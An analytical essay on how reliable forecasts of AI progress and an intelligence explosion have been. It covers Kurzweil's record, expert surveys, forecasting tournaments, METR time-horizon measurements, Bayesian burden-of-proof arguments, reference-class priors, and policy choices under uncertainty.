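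Whether a machine has passed the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, depends on the test's rules. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor calls for two-hour interviews, so his forecast is still open under those rules.

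### Two report cards for Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a score of 86 percent.

Outside graders were much less generous. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's predictions as one of its five cases. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated a little over 40 percent of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true. When he repeated this for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half false.

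Both sets of grades involve a lot of discretion. If a forecaster writes that people will "routinely" talk to their computers, one grader may be satisfied when millions do and another only when most do. The score also depends on how a grader divides a paragraph into separate predictions. The volunteers' scores are the better guide because they had less reason than Kurzweil to resolve doubts in his favor, but neither score measures how hard the predictions were. That would require knowing how many of them an ordinary engineer would have got right in 1999. Kurzweil did a good deal worse predicting 2019 than 2009, and this drop is more informative because he wrote both sets of predictions at the same time and in the same style, one looking twenty years ahead and the other ten.

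### Surveys and the wording of the question

Surveys avoid some of the selection in published predictions because the researchers running them choose whom to ask, although most people they invite don't reply. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. That was thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before, as Sarma and colleagues note, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

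The same researchers gave 2116 as the median date for the full automation of labor, 69 years after their median date for machines outperforming people at every task. Taken literally, the two answers conflict, because jobs consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but the questionnaire told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. When asked about whole occupations, respondents probably imagined something different, such as a machine that does everything a surgeon does.

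Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Forecasts tend to be earlier when people are asked for the year in which the chance will reach 50 percent than when they are asked for the chance by a given year. A coherent forecaster's answers to both questions would lie on the same probability curve. A survey can still show that opinion has moved, as it did between 2022 and 2023, but framing makes its median date uncertain by at least a decade, regardless of whether the experts are right.

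### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The answers to 38 of the questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

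Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

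Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. These figures exaggerate how wrong the forecasters were, because the four results are not independent. All of them followed from fast progress in language models, so the errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

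Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

### Errors in both directions

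A group that expected rapid progress did better at forecasting AI benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
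| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They also expected the public to worry about AI roughly three times as much as it did. No single correction, such as moving every AI forecast a few years earlier, would have fixed all these errors.

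### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, 2025). According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts responded in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

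It took about a year. The 2026 results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The experts were right that it was more likely than not, but spreading their 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040 would have put only about 5 percent on the first fourteen months. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict the date of a solution, because solving it depended on an insight and not on "grind", their term for steady work that is easier to schedule.

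The panel forecast AGI again between April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. For the unconditional chance to reach 50 percent, the conditional chance must be 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so interpolating between those dates gives about 2057.

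The panel's short-range forecasts soon looked cautious. The median expert expected AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter-term one. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours in the fall of 2027, but the median expert did not expect AI to reach 80 percent success on tasks of eight hours or more until 2030. Experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have considered each question separately.

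Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel also raised its estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, whose questions shifted from dates to possible benefits, including ten more years of life expectancy.

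### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

A forecast can be hard to score even when it has a number and a deadline. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported at the time was just under five hours. She gave a 20 percent chance to less than 15 hours and the same chance to more than about 40. She had a good forecasting record, having come third among the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey.

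In March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that AI agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, "if we could measure this". Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had written a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She also suspected that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to work on a project of any length, with some agents acting as managers and dividing up the work.

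In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. At face value, this makes the January forecast look excellent and the March one poor. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would take nearly seven months to grow from 27 hours to 100.

But METR had changed the tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November suite included much longer and more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those METR was using at the time. The March guess was right if the November models would have had a horizon four times as long on the earlier tasks, and the January forecast was right if they would have had the same horizon on both. Testing the models on the old suite could not have settled this, because it had too few long tasks to measure horizons much above 16 hours. Cotra had foreseen part of this problem in January, when she wrote that METR would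 need new tasks to measure even 24 hours and that she was not thinking too hard about how they would differ. METR published its first revised suite two weeks later.

The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change 27 hours to anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range supports 24 hours over 100, but it doesn't account for the change of tasks.

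About a dozen METR staff also made forecasts in an informal poll. On average they gave a 68 percent chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29 percent chance that it would pass 32 hours, provided METR was still reporting something comparable. Without that condition, a change in what METR reports could make a forecast right or wrong regardless of how well it predicted AI progress.

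Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 during the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had raised it to 166. Companies have released newer models since. The 166 score is mild evidence that progress ran close to what she expected.

### What a good short-range record is worth

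The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. If accuracy over a few years carried over to longer forecasts, the best forecasters should have leaned toward one view of these risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast 2025 about equally well.

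People who disagree about 2045 often agree about next year. Predictions that assume a constant doubling time for METR's time horizon are still hard to tell apart a year ahead from predictions that assume the doubling time shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling. A forecaster who believes in a critical date in 2029 may therefore earn the same score for 2027 as one who doesn't.

Short-range scores also reward people for expecting trends to continue. If a trend breaks in one year out of twenty, someone who always predicts that it will continue will be right 95 percent of the time but wrong in the only year when the forecast mattered. A singularity would be a break of this kind, so the trend formula's success in the 2022 tournament is not evidence for or against one.

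Even a perfect record of predicting AI benchmarks would also be of very little help in predicting how AI performs on real work, because the two can differ widely. Naam estimates that, at an 80 percent success rate, benchmarks implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times his estimate for real work inside OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes.

A good record justifies trust in forecasts of the same kind over a similar period, such as next year's benchmark scores. It can help in judging forecasts of a singularity only if it covers intermediate events to which the opposing sides gave different probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been much closer, but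 if he doesn't, the result will barely separate the two groups, since both thought he probably wouldn't.

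## How much evidence is enough

Skeptics often answer forecasts of a singularity with the rule, popularized by Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which only strong evidence can make credible. People who accept the rule can still disagree about how low the prior is and how strong the evidence has become.

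### The rule in odds

In terms of odds, the rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance has prior odds of 1 to 99, so raising that chance to 50 percent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99.

| Prior probability | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
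|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 81 |

Suppose a neighbor is 900 times more likely to report a horse in the street when there is one than when there isn't. Next to a riding school, where the chance of a horse might be 10 percent, the report raises it to 99 percent. In the middle of a city, where the chance might be 1 in 10,000, the same report raises it to only 8 percent.

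### What a steady trend is worth

Decades of exponential growth in computing are weaker evidence that the growth will continue than they seem, because the main alternative to an exponential, an S-curve that hasn't started to level off, would have produced nearly the same data so far.

Suppose a new measurement falls exactly on the exponential, and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the rival S-curve would by now be a fraction g below the exponential, the likelihood ratio in favor of the exponential is

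e^(g² / (2 × 0.1²)).

The gap g depends on how high the rival's ceiling is.

| Rival's ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Gap today | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1.005 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 7.4 |
| 2.3 | 30% | 90 |

The measurement makes a ceiling at 2.3 times today's level hard to believe, but it leaves a ceiling at 99 times today's level almost exactly as probable as before. Ten such measurements raise the likelihood ratio favoring exponential growth over the higher ceiling only from 1.005 to 1.05. The true figures are lower because the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data.

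Several trends can also be weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a set of mathematics benchmarks had all accelerated. Suppose each speedup is five times more probable if an intelligence explosion is coming. If the three findings were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 125, enough to raise a 1 percent prior to 56 percent. But reasoning models probably account for much of all three speedups. If they account for everything, the second and third speedups add no evidence to the first, so the ratio stays at 5 and the probability rises only to about 5 percent.

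### Thorstad's case for a heavy burden

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude and causes a fundamental break in history. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

He gives five reasons. One is the burden of proof itself, since growth this fast for this long would be so unusual that its defenders owe many excellent reasons to expect it. The others are ways in which growth could slow down:

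- Good ideas become harder to find. Researchers are like people fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, who catch the easy fish first. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps speed up without limit and the rest don't speed up at all, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster.
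- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if they draw too much power.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing led to roughly linear gains.

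These reasons to doubt an explosion vary in strength. In the models of AI research, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas prevents an explosion only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last. A bottleneck that limits the speedup to tenfold would still allow a decade's progress in a year.

The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points gives the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1. A program whose rating rises by 400 points every few years is improving linearly in points and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

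### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers (2010) defended his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and the first also applies to any argument based on a single year of rapid progress.

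Nick Bostrom's argument has more structure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's model, optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the AI system does the work, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², which produces hyperbolic growth. In one version of the model, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months.

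To support the claim that recalcitrance was falling, Bostrom suggested that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that research effort on chips had risen eighteen-fold, and concluded that recalcitrance had been increasing.

That conclusion holds for effort per doubling, but Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity grew about 3-million-fold and research effort eighteen-fold, so the effort needed to add one unit of capacity fell by a factor of about 160,000. If chip capacity were intelligence (I), that effort would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and the growth rate would be proportional to I^1.8, which still gives a critical date.

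Thorstad's objection that chip capacity is not intelligence is more serious. Each doubling of capacity adds a roughly fixed number of chess rating points. If it also adds a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort needed per unit of intelligence rose eighteen-fold, and Bostrom's equation does not produce an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom's other suggestions are less developed. He suggests that an AI system could read the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad points out that humanity already has that knowledge and that it has helped people only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. This is possible, but he gives no evidence that such an insight exists.

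### Whether the burden is lower than it looks

Holden Karnofsky considers "that's too wild" a reasonable first reaction to forecasts of AI that transforms the world, and has tried to work out how much evidence should overcome that reaction. He gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together contain 100,000 centuries, the prior probability that any given century is the most important is 1 in 100,000, and if civilization lasts for billions of years, it is less than 1 in 10 million. Raising the probability from 1 in 10 million to 15 percent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million.

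Karnofsky answers that this century is not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and AI research began less than a century ago. He thinks that if people ever establish a lasting galaxy-wide civilization, they will probably do it within the next thousand centuries, which gives each of those centuries a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that chance to 15 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 176, one ten-thousandth of the earlier figure. He thinks other unusual features of the present further reduce the evidence needed.

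This is a good reply to anyone who treats all centuries alike. But a forecaster who uses recent growth to raise the prior can't count it again as evidence that growth will accelerate.

A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues that if economic growth has been hyperbolic for thousands of years, as in Roodman's model, the hypothesis that the pattern will roughly continue isn't extraordinary. Thorstad has answered elsewhere that history shows moves from slower to faster growth, not growth that keeps accelerating. Population and output figures from before 1500 are too uncertain to decide between these descriptions, so they justify a higher prior for the hypothesis than a record of constant growth would, but not a high one.

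The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to placing the whole burden of proof on one side. He considers two hypotheses: that superintelligence is out of reach before 2100, and that it is within reach. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg dismissed every argument for the second as a "mere logical possibility" and treated the first as true until someone builds a superintelligence. Häggström points out that an opponent could just as well assume the second until someone proves that an obstacle exists. When people worried that the particle collider at CERN might create a dangerous black hole, physicists produced detailed arguments that the risk was tiny, but he sees nothing comparable for superintelligence.

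Häggström is right about his pair of hypotheses, but Thorstad is arguing against a much stronger claim. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that AI reaches human level by 2100, a 50 percent chance that it then accelerates its own progress, and a 20 percent chance that the acceleration lasts through a thousandfold improvement. The probability of all three is 7 percent. So someone can treat both sides of each question fairly and still have a low prior for the whole sequence.

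### Seventy years without success

Another way to set a prior is to ask how long people have been trying to build AGI, meaning programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as people. Historians usually date the field of AI to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so by 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After N failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2), as if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure had come before the real record. With N = 70, the chance of failing again is 71/72 in the first year, 72/73 in the second, and so on. Over twenty years, it is

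71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91 = 0.78.

That leaves a 22 percent chance of AGI by 2046.

The rule is obviously flawed, because it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. With months as the unit instead of years, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) replaces the 50 percent with a lower chance for the first year, 1/X. In the simplest version, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(X + n), which gives

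chance of AGI within 20 years of 2026 = 20/(X + 89).

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson chose X using reference classes, which are sets of comparable past cases. The table shows the formula's results for his values.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 22% |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 14% |
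| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 8% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 5% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.6% |

Three of these rows use the same reference class, and their results differ by a factor of more than twenty. Davidson considers that class the most informative. He lists eleven successes in it, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and acknowledges that a list of successes is a biased sample. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) also stresses how much the choice of reference classes affects the conclusions.

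The 70 years of failure to build AGI should lower forecasts much less than people tend to assume. If the model starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, those failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1/370. A very low forecast must therefore come from a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries, or from evidence outside the model.

Davidson also measured effort in other ways. In one version, each 1 percent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system counts as one attempt, so every doubling adds about 70 attempts, and rapid growth in computing produces many attempts in a few years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted computing. Combining the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he estimated an 8 percent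 chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

These figures are priors that deliberately leave out how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the evidence he left out may well raise them. One of his reference classes, solving mathematical conjectures, had a rate of 1 in 170 a year. That rate described mathematicians working without AI, and it is a poor guide now that Alpöge has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson's figures also cover only AGI, the first step in Chalmers's argument, so the prior for an intelligence explosion has to be lower.

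### How far 2025 and 2026 meet Thorstad's demand

Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to name a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate. But Ho and colleagues' index rises roughly linearly and can be converted into the same exponential horizon, so the time horizon meets Thorstad's challenge only if intelligence should be measured in hours of human work.

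He also asked why more intelligence should bring proportionally more ability to design AI. The closest thing to an answer is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This feedback is real and is much better evidence than Turing's example. But it is also consistent with bottlenecks that cap the speedup at tenfold, because a doubling is well below that limit.

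Suppose people who expect an explosion would have given such a speedup by 2026 a 40 percent chance, and skeptics would have given it 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises a 1 percent prior to about 4 percent and a 20 percent prior to 50 percent. The evidence of 2026 should therefore change the views of people with moderate priors a good deal, but it isn't close to enough to convince someone who started at 1 percent.

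No measurement so far can show that acceleration will last. A commenter on *Summary* asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough for a singularity. Thorstad answered that brief acceleration leads to something like the growth in world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, however long the growth lasts. That seems right if the burst starts near human-level intelligence, where even a tenfold gain could change who is in control.

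Some defenders, including Davidson, now distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one that needs less growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly enough to affect safety.

Thorstad rejected this move in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He called the weak version an entirely different claim and accused its supporters of backpedaling from what earlier writers had said. He acknowledged that some people had built models in reply, but thought the research behind *AI 2027* was not good enough to establish its conclusions. This was a year before METR's work at Anthropic.

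He is right that evidence for the weak claim doesn't support the strong one. But the weak claim has a higher prior, because it requires less, and METR's findings bear on it directly. Its truth doesn't depend on whether its supporters once believed something bolder.

### What a forecast should supply

A forecaster can do several things to make a prediction worth weighing, and earlier work supplies a model for each.

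| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A defined event | Thorstad asks for a quantity, a pattern of growth and a resulting break in history |
| A rule for choosing data, fixed in advance | Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves |
| Rival curves | Moss fitted four to METR's data, and Epoch AI compared eight |
| Out-of-sample tests | Nagy and colleagues forecast costs from earlier data for 62 technologies |
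| Stated uncertainty | Farmer and Lafond derived how fast errors grow with the forecast horizon |
| A result that would refute it | Nordhaus listed what should change in economic statistics first |

Modis complained that Kurzweil neglected several of these, and his own milestones lack a rule for choosing new ones.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact definition of a singularity in the sense of infinite growth by a finite date. Let Tₙ be the time it takes to develop generation n of AI and ΔAₙ the resulting improvement. There is a singularity if and only if the times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. Chalmers's machines, each 10 percent better than the last and built in half the time, meet both conditions. If every generation needs at least a month of training, the times add up to infinity and there is no singularity, however large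 the improvements. A forecaster who thinks this minimum is realistic therefore needs another definition, such as Davidson's threshold of 30 percent economic growth a year.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) looks to physical supply for a result that would count against a forecast. It derives a threshold for runaway growth that depends on how readily chips, power and other inputs expand as investment grows. If factories or power grids hold back expansion for long enough, a 10 percent increase in capital brings less than a 10 percent increase in the inputs, which weakens the feedback. Analysts could estimate the threshold from records of chip production and power construction. However, the framework defines the response of inputs to investment as a limit over infinite time, and any real record covers only a few years. As with any extrapolated trend, data showing that supply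 has kept up so far would not show that it will continue to.

The doomsday equation met several of these requirements. Von Foerster and colleagues defined the quantity, gave a date with a margin of error and made a forecast that could be proved wrong, as it was. Meeting the requirements lets other people find out sooner if a forecast is false, but it doesn't make the forecast likely to be true.

### Acting before the evidence is in

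Few homeowners expect a fire this year, but most buy insurance. If a precaution costs 2 percent of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. Someone with a prior of 1 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to justify the precaution, compared with 99 to consider the loss as likely as not.

If there is no limit to how large the imagined loss can be, this reasoning can justify any precaution, however improbable the loss. In the *Into AI Safety* interview, Thorstad notes that philosophers call this feature of expected-value reasoning fanaticism, and that it is hard to reject without accepting other odd results. He also stresses that the money could be spent in other ways, such as saving lives now for about $5,000 each. In his paper, he adds that if powerful AI is far off, safety methods designed for today's systems may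 be useless for later ones, and later generations may be richer and better informed.

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. The table starts from METR's time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and compares a constant doubling time of 3.6 months with one that shrinks by 10 percent at each doubling. It assumes that measurements typically err by a factor of two, close to what METR reported for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the likelihood ratio from one measurement that falls exactly on either curve.

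| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 390 hours | 1.1 |
| May 2028 | 860 hours | 2,600 hours | 3.5 |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours | 1,200 |

For the first year and a half, measurements would barely distinguish the two curves. After two years, a single measurement would be enough to tell them apart, but the accelerating curve would then be only a year from its critical date. To make that measurement, METR would also need tasks that take a skilled person more than a working year.

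The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for clear proof may act too late.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as they were in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the need for such rules, since most of its key evidence was redacted. A duty to report how much computing goes into experiments, for example, would cost little and would help whichever side is right.

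Another option is to decide in advance what to do if AI reaches a certain level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how they would respond. This approach requires no agreement about when AI will reach a threshold, but it does require a reliable way to measure whether it has. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR estimates the actual speedup at between 1.3 and 3 times. Who carries the burden of proof depends on which end of that range must pass 2 before the company has to respond. The company already has to act if the top is enough, but not if the bottom must pass 2 as well.

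In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. They write about human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to a singularity. A trustworthy probability can come from a record of similar events, as it does for car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as it does for asteroid impacts. Neither exists here, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment that nobody can check. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers that reasonable people can reject.

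The range of results from Davidson's reference classes supports those who doubt that such forecasts are reliable. But a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if it never states a number. Reporting rules are easy to defend at almost any probability, but more expensive measures need a higher one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A measure that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent is worth taking at the experts' figure but not at the superforecasters'.
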